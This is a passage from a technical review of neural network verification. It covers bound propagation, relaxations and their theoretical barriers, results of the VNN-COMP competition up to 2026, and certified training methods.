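A closed branch contains information that can help elsewhere. Let $d_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists with neurons 3 and 8 on and neuron 5 off. Any counterexample must then differ in at least one of these states, so it satisfies

$$d_3 + d_8 - d_5 \le 1$$

Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut. It excludes some solutions of the relaxed problem but no possible counterexample. It is equivalent to a clause in NeuralSAT, the clause-learning verifier from the previous section. But it is also linear, so it can tighten a bound even while each $d_i$ can still take values between 0 and 1 in the relaxed problem. A verifier can give each cut a multiplier, much as it does with a split.

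α,β-CROWN, which combines all of these techniques, has used two methods with cuts. Its developers added the second, BICCOS, in 2024. BICCOS infers cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved, and Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that it needs no external mixed-integer solver, which helps on large networks. In 2025 the developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the limits on hidden neurons. According to their description in Kaulen and colleagues, it can cut the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half on one kind of question about the stability of controlled systems.

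### Why these steps suit graphics processors

The backward substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. Different branches need the same operations with different numbers, so a GPU can bound many branches at once. Standard software for training networks also computes the gradients for α and β. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel on a GPU.

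Wang and colleagues measured the effect on three small classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each classifier came with 100 properties and a limit of one hour per property. These are the results for the one they call Base:

| Verifier | How it bounds a branch | Average time | Average branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear programming solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
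| Fast-and-Complete | linear bounds without the split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR's splitting rule | linear bounds with multipliers | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | linear bounds with multipliers | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN with FSB examined about 200 times as many branches as BaBSR and still finished 20 times sooner. BaBSR spent more than two seconds on an average branch and β-CROWN less than a thousandth of a second. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Wang and colleagues took the figures for the older verifiers from those verifiers' own developers. A difference of this size is still hard to put down to hardware alone. It suggests that many cheap bounds are worth more than a few expensive ones, at least on networks of this size.

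### Dual bounds, zonotopes and star sets

Dvijotham and colleagues, whose 2018 method Critch and Krueger cited as a sign of feasibility, also used multipliers, but they applied them to the network's own equations. Their method lets the layers disagree and charges a price for each disagreement. For the example network, with prices $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2) + \mu_1 (x_1 + x_2 - z_1) + \mu_2 (x_1 - x_2 - z_2)$$

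where $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be anything from −2 to 2, whatever the inputs are. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ do match the inputs, both price terms vanish and only $y$ is left. The maximum is therefore a valid upper limit on $y$ for any prices, which is why the method can stop early and still give a sound answer. The maximization is also easy, because it falls apart into separate problems for each neuron and for the inputs.

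With both Lagrange multipliers at 0, the limit is 4, as with intervals. With both at ½, each neuron contributes at most 1 and the inputs contribute at most 1, for a total of 3. No other multipliers do better, so the best limit is the same as the one from the linear bounds. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLUs and most other common nonlinear functions, the best multipliers give the same limit as the best convex relaxation of each neuron on its own. A convex region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest convex region containing its graph is a triangle, with the upper line as one side and the ReLU itself as the other two.

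Other verifiers carry a whole set of possible values forward through the network. A zonotope is a set with a centre and several directions, in which each direction's coefficient can vary from −1 to 1:

$$\{\, c + e_1 g_1 + \dots + e_k g_k : -1 \le e_i \le 1 \,\}$$

Linear layers turn one zonotope into another without loss. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds one new direction for the gap. In the example, each neuron becomes $z/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e$, so $y$ lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as CROWN's. The lower limit is worse than the interval limit of 0, because the lower line must have the same slope as the upper one. CROWN gains much of its advantage over the earlier zonotope methods by dropping that requirement. CORA and PyRAT, two of the competition's regular entrants, are based on zonotopes. CORA has also used polynomial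 zonotopes, which are curved and can enclose non-convex sets.

A star set is similar, but its coefficients can be subject to any linear constraints, instead of each just staying between −1 and 1. This makes exact analysis possible because the verifier can split a star at an unstable ReLU into an "on" part and an "off" part that are both stars. The number of stars can double at each unstable neuron, as in exact enumeration, and the verifier needs a linear programming solver to compute bounds from them. The verifiers nnenum and NNV both use star sets. NNV first searches for a counterexample by simulation, then uses coarse approximations, and runs exact analysis only if those fail. When a property is false, exact analysis can return the complete set of inputs that violate it rather than a single counterexample.

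### Where the bounds become too loose

All these methods lose precision as networks get deeper. Interval arithmetic loses precision even on linear layers. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, one layer turns them into their sum and difference, and the next layer does the same again. The results are $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, which lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. Every two such layers make the bounds too wide by another factor of two, so after twenty layers they are about a thousand times too wide.

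Backward substitution avoids this loss because it collects terms, but it still depends on $l$ and $u$ at every unstable ReLU. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at $z = 0$, where it equals $-ul/(u-l)$. For a range from −2 to 2 the gap is 1, and for a range from −4 to 4 it is 2. Loose limits in an early layer therefore make the lines there looser, which loosens the limits in the next layer.

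The number of unstable neurons matters as much as the depth. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has weights $w_i$ and receives the value $v$ at the unaltered input. It becomes unstable once

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| > |v|$$

Raising ε therefore makes more neurons unstable, and a wider layer has more neurons that can become unstable. Each unstable neuron adds a gap to the relaxation. Splitting on the neuron removes that gap but can double the number of branches, so splitting is practical only while few neurons are unstable or the bounds close most branches early.

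### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, many research groups were competing to compute linear relaxations faster or more precisely. Salman and colleagues asked how much these efforts could gain at best. They relaxed each ReLU to a triangle, the smallest convex region possible when each neuron is treated on its own, and solved the resulting problem exactly.

This took a lot of computation, because a solver had to find the best $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, with a separate linear program for each, before it could bound the output. Salman and colleagues ran these programs in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total. They compared this method, LP-ALL, with a fast approximate method called LP-GREEDY, an attack that searches for counterexamples, and an exact mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per question.

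One set of experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The table gives limits on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some change of at most ε:

| Training | ε | Exact solver: at least | Exact solver: at most | LP-ALL: at most | LP-GREEDY: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
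| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For easy verification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, the perfect relaxation improves on the fast method by about nine percentage points, but for at least 13% of the test images, the exact solver proved robustness and LP-ALL could not. No better algorithm for the same relaxation could prove those images robust.

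The rows for ordinary training also show how quickly exact methods fail as ε grows, even on a network with only 200 hidden neurons. The exact solver left some questions unsettled after an hour, which creates a gap between its two limits. That gap rises from 3 percentage points at ε = 0.02 to 28 at 0.03 and 41 at 0.05.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which they could prove robustness, using ten images of digits and ten colour photographs. On the digits, for networks with ordinary training or training against attacks, the provable ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. On the photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all networks. Part of the gap could be due to weak attacks, so the comparison with the exact solver is better evidence.

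Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that a large family of methods, including CROWN without splits and the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues, cannot beat the triangle relaxation. They also found that this relaxation was often loose on the networks they tried. The last row shows that the relaxation need not be loose for a network whose training made it easy to verify.

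### Constraints on several neurons at once

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately, so one way to avoid it is to relax several neurons together. In the example, the triangle relaxation allows the inputs to the two neurons to vary independently between −2 and 2. But the inputs always satisfy $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, so they can't both be close to 2. A verifier that relaxes both neurons together can derive $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ and prove the property without splitting.

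PRIMA is one of the strongest verifiers that use such multi-neuron constraints. Wang and colleagues compared it with CROWN and β-CROWN by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust:

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
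| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 18.2% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Digits, small convolutional | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Photographs, large convolutional | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |

PRIMA verified many more images than CROWN on all four networks, which suggests that multi-neuron constraints help. But β-CROWN, which relaxes each neuron separately and uses branch and bound, verified more images than PRIMA on every network and took less time per image. On the two fully connected networks, β-CROWN also used a mixed-integer solver, which spent most of the time budget tightening the bounds on hidden neurons. β-CROWN left 14% of images unsettled on the five-layer network and 20% on the eight-layer one. This is consistent with depth loosening the bounds, although the two networks may differ in other ways.

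Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that takes more computation, can account for interactions among all the neurons in a layer. On one digit classifier, a semidefinite verifier reached a certified accuracy of 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN reached 70.5% and took 21 seconds per image.

It is also possible to pass the barrier with one neuron at a time by looking at more than the single number that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation of this kind, and a fast propagation algorithm that beats the best possible method behind the barrier. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small example of how the extra information helps. For inputs between 0 and 1, the larger of two numbers is

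$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Grouping unstable neurons together doesn't help, because there is only one. But a relaxation that also takes $x_2$ into account can include the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most $1 - x_2$, which lowers the bound to exactly 1.

Mao and colleagues then proved that multi-neuron constraints cannot remove the barrier entirely, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof uses a network whose first layer of ReLUs maps one input to (2, 0) and another to (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which no input produces. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, the distance from the first layer's output $(u_1, u_2)$ to that midpoint. The minimum distance over the points that inputs can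 produce is 1, but even the tightest convex relaxation of each layer includes (1, 1) and so gives a lower bound of 0. Multiplying the network's output by a large enough number makes this error arbitrarily large.

Constraints that span several layers have the same limitation unless they span the whole network. If a constraint can span at most a fixed fraction of the layers, one can insert layers that only copy their inputs until the two parts of the network are too far apart for a single constraint to link them. Mao and colleagues call the result a universal convex barrier, and they have checked their proofs in Lean, the proof assistant that Selsam and colleagues used for their training software. The theorem shows that bad networks exist for every relaxation, but not how often training produces one.

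A complete verifier therefore can't rely on a relaxation alone and must combine it with splitting or something equivalent. Mao and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more branches with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and that on one constructed network it needs exponentially fewer. These results count the branches needed to compute exact limits, but a verifier that only has to get below a threshold can often stop sooner. The best layer-by-layer relaxation also takes a great deal of computation on a large network, so the saving in branches would have to outweigh much more computation per branch.

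## What the yearly competition shows about size and scope, 2020 to 2026

Theorems about relaxations leave open how hard trained networks are to verify in practice. The best record of that difficulty comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which researchers have held every year since 2020. It bears on two of the four hopes: that verifiers would scale, and that specifications would come to express what matters for safety.

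### Instances, time limits and scores

An instance is one network with one specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier with 100 different images. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours. The organizers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, entrants could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors or one with fewer processors and a graphics processor. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

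A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, 0 if it stops without an answer or runs out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they settle disagreements between tools by running the network on the claimed counterexample and checking whether it violates the specification. A false claim of proof goes unpenalized if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

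Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had in 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, entered a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple. It runs an attack to look for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with tuned ones. It never splits the problem into subproblems. SuperSimple settled 1,551 instances (46%).

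SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Finding faults is therefore the easier half of the job, and branch and bound earns its keep mainly on properties that are true. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which explains some of the difference.)

Almost a third of the regular instances come from one benchmark on very small text classifiers. Without it, the winner's share drops only to 91%, but SuperSimple's to 32%.

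### What can be compared across the years

Comparing these percentages with the share solved in 2020 or 2021 would be misleading, because benchmark proposers choose instances to suit the verifiers available at the time. For example, the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, made it harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could verify. They also made it easier by dropping two of the four networks they had used in 2022. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the remaining instances, a figure that depends as much on the selection as on the tool.

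Instances from earlier competitions make a better comparison. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen took instances from four older benchmarks: the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and three sets of small image classifiers, one of them from 2021. They argue that many existing instances are now too easy or too hard to distinguish modern verifiers, so they used Relusplitter to produce harder versions. Their benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, with 13,000 to 625,000 parameters. Two tools solved all 120 instances in 2026, so at least part of the early material is clearly too easy for the best verifiers now, even after being deliberately made harder.

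The size of the largest network also grew until 2022, when the competition added VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. VGG-16 was still the largest network of stated size in 2026. The number and variety of questions have grown more recently. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 benchmarks in the regular track of 2025, and there were 24 in 2026.

### Why parameter counts mislead

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but whether a proof about it is a proof about a system of practical size depends on the property. For its specifications, Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University picked images and, in each, some pixels at random. The verifier has to prove that small changes to those pixels cannot change the network's answer. The easiest specifications allow one pixel to change, and the hardest allow all 150,528 input values to.

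Four tools proved the first fifteen of the eighteen instances, and α,β-CROWN took about ten seconds on most of them. It alone proved all eighteen, taking more than 1,000 seconds on each of the last three. At least one of its proofs therefore covers changes to the whole picture, although the benchmark is known for single-pixel questions. But the description does not give how far each value may move, which matters at least as much as how many may move. If the changes are tiny, few neurons are unstable, so the millions of weights add multiplications but few extra cases to check.

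The following figures from the 2026 competition show how weakly size and difficulty are related:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Image generators joined to a second network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
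| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Text classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

The lattice networks owe their size partly to the way their proposer wrote them down. He stacked several separate computation paths into one fully connected network, which fills the weight matrices with zeros. The image generators do have many working parameters, but only five numbers control the picture, so a verifier can split the input ranges. (Some published sizes are also wrong. The overview table by Ladner and colleagues gives an object detector between 1 and 308 inputs, apparently copied from a benchmark on database software. The detector takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers.)

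The vision transformers have nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16 but are much harder to verify. Their attention steps are harder to bound than ReLUs, and transformers are also the architecture behind language models. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had already made the networks narrow, limited them to two or three layers, and replaced one kind of normalization with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. With ε at 1/255, a single step of brightness, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

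Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, at about one second each, and took first place on the benchmark. I would not rely on those 200 proofs, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Other tools also had little chance of refuting a false result on this one, since its proposers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample.

Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 190 came from five benchmarks of image classifiers, including the vision transformers. In these benchmarks, thousands of inputs can vary at once. In another set of 45 instances, on traffic signs, the tools found 36 counterexamples and proved no properties.

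### A verified classifier on an unverified language model

The text benchmark, safeNLP, comes closest to the worries about deception in ARCHES. Its proposers point out that European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users ask. A chatbot can do this reliably only if it recognizes the question. One of the benchmark's two classifiers looks for such questions, and the other looks for medical queries, where bad advice could do harm.

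The pipeline has four steps:

1. Take a sentence such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generate variants with the same meaning. Some variants have altered characters or words, and a language model writes others.
2. Convert every variant into a vector of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a language model that places sentences of similar meaning near each other.
3. Draw the smallest box around those vectors, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 30 numbers.
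4. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The classifier in step 4 has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 2 outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. Verification does not cover Sentence-BERT, so a new way of asking the question is not guaranteed to land in the box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

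α,β-CROWN and one other tool settled all 1,080 instances. They proved 418 and refuted 662, so the property failed for 61% of the boxes, even though the proposers had trained the classifiers to be robust on exactly such boxes. The proofs that did succeed establish that a small filter treats a region of vectors consistently. They do not establish what the chatbot will answer.

### Control certificates, aircraft and power grids

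Some newer benchmarks go beyond local robustness and check a condition over every state a machine can be in, within set limits. One of them, cersyve, does this for controllers in simple control tasks with two to six state variables.

Consider a car heading for a wall. The safety constraint is that it must not touch the wall, but a car one metre away at high speed meets that constraint and will still crash. If the car is at distance $d$ with speed $v$, and can brake at a rate $b$, it can stop in time only when $v^2 \le 2bd$. A safety certificate is a function $V$ that marks out such a set of recoverable states, here with $V = v^2 - 2bd$. In general, a state $s$ belongs to the set if $V(s) \le 0$, and two conditions have to hold:

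$$V(s) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c(s) \le 0, \qquad V(s) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(s') \le 0$$

Here $c(s) \le 0$ means that state $s$ meets the safety constraint, and $s'$ is the next state after the controller acts. The first condition requires every state in the set to be safe, and the second requires that the system never leave the set. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever.

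In cersyve, the certificate is a neural network. The proposers combined it with the controller, the constraint and the equations of motion into a single network that a standard verifier can handle. These combined networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all twelve instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. For each task, the proposers supplied one certificate straight from training and one fine-tuned certificate, so given the even split, fine-tuning may well have repaired the faults.

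Another benchmark concerns the Lyapunov stability of a four-rotor drone, simplified to two dimensions. A Lyapunov function $V$ is smallest at the position the drone should return to, and the drone is stable if $V$ falls at every step. The properties to be verified cover random rings of states in which $V$ lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a newcomer, each proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. No other tool settled more than nine, all by counterexample.

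In a 2026 report on a sister competition, Sasaki and colleagues write that VNN-COMP focuses on open-loop specifications, in which the network's output does not affect its later inputs. The two control benchmarks largely get around this limit. Akintunde's method needed ten linked copies of a network to cover ten steps, but a certificate requires checking only one step, because ordinary mathematics extends the result to all later steps. This is progress towards assessing the "interaction with the real world" that interested Critch and Krueger, but it depends on a model of that world. The flying robot benchmark uses a small neural network trained to approximate the robot's equations of motion in place of the equations themselves, so any errors in that network carry over to the proof.

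Industry has also contributed questions. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied three networks that read sensor data and predict how long a component will last. Airlines could use such predictions to schedule repairs, and pilots could see them in flight. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- robustness, when between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5% to 40%;
- monotonicity, when readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%;
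- "if-then" rules, which require a prediction in a given range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

Seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. In a second Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose network has 1.2 million inputs, the tools refuted all six properties.

The company's stated reason for taking part is that certification authorities will want high-assurance methods before they approve machine learning in safety-critical aircraft functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), one of these authorities, published a report with Collins Aerospace in April 2023 on using formal methods for this purpose. This is the best sign in the competition's record of progress toward the fourth hope, that proofs would count in deployment decisions. It shows that a regulator is interested, but not that any approval has yet depended on a proof.

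Some of these applications were hard to express in the competition's specification language. In a benchmark on electricity grids, a network predicts how to run generators, and the verifier checks how badly the prediction could violate physical limits, such as the capacity of a power line. The limits involve sines and cosines, which the language could not express, so the proposers built the formulas into the network. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances. A new version of the language, released in 2026, allows nonlinear formulas and properties that relate several networks to one another.

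A benchmark can have a realistic subject and still cover too small a range to be useful. One benchmark tests whether a robot still recognizes objects when its camera moves. Its proposers give 0.01 millimetres as an example of how far the camera may move and 0.00025 degrees as an example of how far it may turn. Three tools settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances.

### Vibecheck

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a verifier that had not existed a few months earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which mostly used the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software whose code a language model writes from people's descriptions of what they want. Vibecheck combines most of the methods in the two previous sections: linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets, a mixed-integer solver, and branch and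 bound on a graphics processor.

| Tool | Score, regular track | Instances settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

Vibecheck reached the top score on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It beat several tools that teams had developed over years, including nnenum, which comes from Bak's own group and finished eleventh.

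The conditions suited a programming agent unusually well. The main methods were already public, some with open-source code, and anyone could download thousands of test questions to measure a verifier's performance. Bak, one of the competition's two general chairs, had also worked on verifiers for years and knew exactly what to ask for. The result shows that building a strong verifier takes far less expert labour than it did in 2020, though not that a novice could do the same.

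Vibecheck's proofs can be trusted only if its own code is correct, and a language model wrote that code. Its clean record is encouraging, especially since it also took first place on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. But the competition can penalize a false proof only when someone finds a counterexample, so the record is strong evidence that Vibecheck was tested well but weaker evidence that its code is correct.

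### Tuning to public benchmarks

Critch and Krueger's warning about published specifications has a parallel in the competition, where the developers of verifiers see the benchmarks before they submit.

As a precaution, the organizers had entrants choose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, according to Kaulen and colleagues. On the VNN-COMP website, the organizers also ask people who propose benchmarks to generate instances from a random seed, so that entrants may know the networks and the type of property but not which images will come up. This prevents entrants from storing answers, but they can still choose the best settings for each benchmark.

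Many teams tune their tools for the competition. NNV's developers write that they tailor their approach to the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version for the competition and tells users to use the main version for any other purpose. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool, unlike many others, needs no tuning. NeuralSAT came fourth, but its method also differs from its rivals' in other ways, so its rank is weak evidence of how much tuning helps.

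Entrants also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, since the people who build verifiers know best what is worth trying, but it tilts the benchmarks towards networks and properties that existing methods can nearly handle. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include reducing tool tuning and using scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

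Tuning inflates the success rate that someone with a new network should expect, although a property that α,β-CROWN proved with special settings is just as true as one it proved with default settings. Kaulen offers SuperSimple partly as an indication of what a non-expert could achieve. The main version of a leading verifier would presumably do better than SuperSimple's 46% and worse than the winner's 94%. ARCHES proposed keeping some specifications secret until the final decision about deployment. Nobody could tune the verifier to those specifications in advance, so the lower part of that range is more relevant to the proposal.

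## Certified robustness by training and by random noise

The verifiers in the previous sections try to prove properties of a network that has already been trained. Researchers can also change the network, or the way people use it, so that the proof becomes easy. For local robustness, they have done this by training against a bound on the worst case, by building layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and by taking a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. These methods have given guarantees for much larger networks than the competition's verifiers have handled, but they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

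The results depend on how one measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single input value, so with ε = 2/255 every colour value in a photograph may move by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if 1 stands for the full brightness range, an $\ell_2$ change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8.

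### Training against a bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives a wrong answer. For robustness, the number to reduce is the worst-case loss, the highest loss over all allowed changes to the input. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers use substitutes on either side of it:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}$$

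An attack gives the lower one, because it finds some bad input but perhaps not the worst. Bound propagation gives the upper one.

Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats, and let $m$ be its dog score minus its cat score. On a photograph of a dog, a common loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. If $m = 3$ on the unaltered photograph, the loss is 0.05. An attack finds an altered version with $m = 1$ and a loss of 0.31. Interval arithmetic guarantees only that $m$ never falls below −2, so the loss is at most 2.13. The worst-case loss is therefore between 0.31 and 2.13.

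Adversarial training minimizes the attack loss. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting networks often withstand attacks, but that verifiers cannot determine in a feasible time whether they are robust. Interval training minimizes the upper loss instead. It usually starts with ε = 0 and raises ε gradually to the target, which keeps the training stable. It adjusts the weights until even the crude interval bounds give a positive margin on many training images, and a fast verifier can then prove robustness.

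Training on interval bounds makes the network less capable. Interval widths grow with the absolute values of the weights, so the training favours small weights and neurons that rarely switch between on and off. Cohen and colleagues quote a similar observation about networks trained on a different bound in 2018, in which many filters had weights of exactly zero.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

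Training with a tighter bound has not always produced a better network, even though a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss. In the results that De Palma and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, plain interval training reached a certified accuracy of 34.97%, and CROWN-IBP, which adds CROWN's linear bounds for part of the training, reached 33.38%. COLT, which runs attacks inside a tighter relaxation, reached only 27.5%, although it was the best method of its time at 2/255. These networks differ in other ways, including how their developers initialized them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

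De Palma and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds create harder optimization problems. CROWN's lower line shows how this can happen. For a ReLU whose input lies between $l$ and $u$, the line has slope 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$, and slope 0 otherwise. Let $l = -1$. If a training step raises $u$ from 0.99 to 1.01, the slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the lower limit on the neuron's output falls from 0 to −1. Gradient descent relies on the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect the coming jump. With interval bounds, the same neuron's lower limit stays at 0 and its upper limit rises by only 0.02.

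Training also changes the network that the bound describes. A verifier is applied to a fixed network and can prove less when its bounds are loose. Training can move towards networks on which interval bounds are tight, so their looseness on an arbitrary network matters less.

### Mixing the attack and the bound

MTL-IBP, one of three methods that De Palma and colleagues introduced, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

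$$L = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{bound}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

(This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) For the dog photograph, α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.33, which is close to the attack loss, and α = 0.5 gives 1.22. Raising α makes the network easier to verify but steadily lowers its ordinary accuracy.

The best setting depends on ε. It was around 0.5 at ε = 8/255 and between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255. When ε is small, branch and bound can do most of the verification after training, so training needs to favour verifiability only slightly. Branch and bound is less effective at larger ε, so training has to favour verifiability more.

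De Palma and colleagues found that the losses closest to the true worst case did not produce the best networks, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. They estimated the worst case on held-out images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per rival class. At 2/255, the best networks came from losses above the estimate, and at 8/255 from losses below it. Their other two methods, which mix the attack and the bound in different ways, gave similar results, so being able to tune the mixture seems to matter more than the formula.

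They also tuned their settings on the same images they used for the final evaluation, which they describe as standard practice in the field. Each proof is still valid for its image, but the percentages are probably a little too high as predictions for new images.

### Certified accuracy in 2020 and 2026

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train classifiers on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. This table compares the results that Ladner and colleagues report for his standard-width networks with the best results from around 2020 in De Palma's collection. The older TinyImageNet figures are from 2021.

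| Test | Ordinary accuracy, c. 2020 | Certified, c. 2020 | Ordinary accuracy, 2026 | Certified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 46.29% | 33.38% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 25.62% | 17.93% | 41.21% | 27.81% |

At a radius of 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by 11 percentage points in six years, but certified accuracy rose by only 2. The 2026 certified accuracy is lower than that of SortNet, a 2022 network built from special units that limit the effect of $\ell_\infty$ changes. SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39% and an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. Progress was better at the smaller radii, especially on TinyImageNet.

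The loss of ordinary accuracy is large. The 2026 network for 8/255 classifies 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while networks without any guarantee easily exceed 90%.

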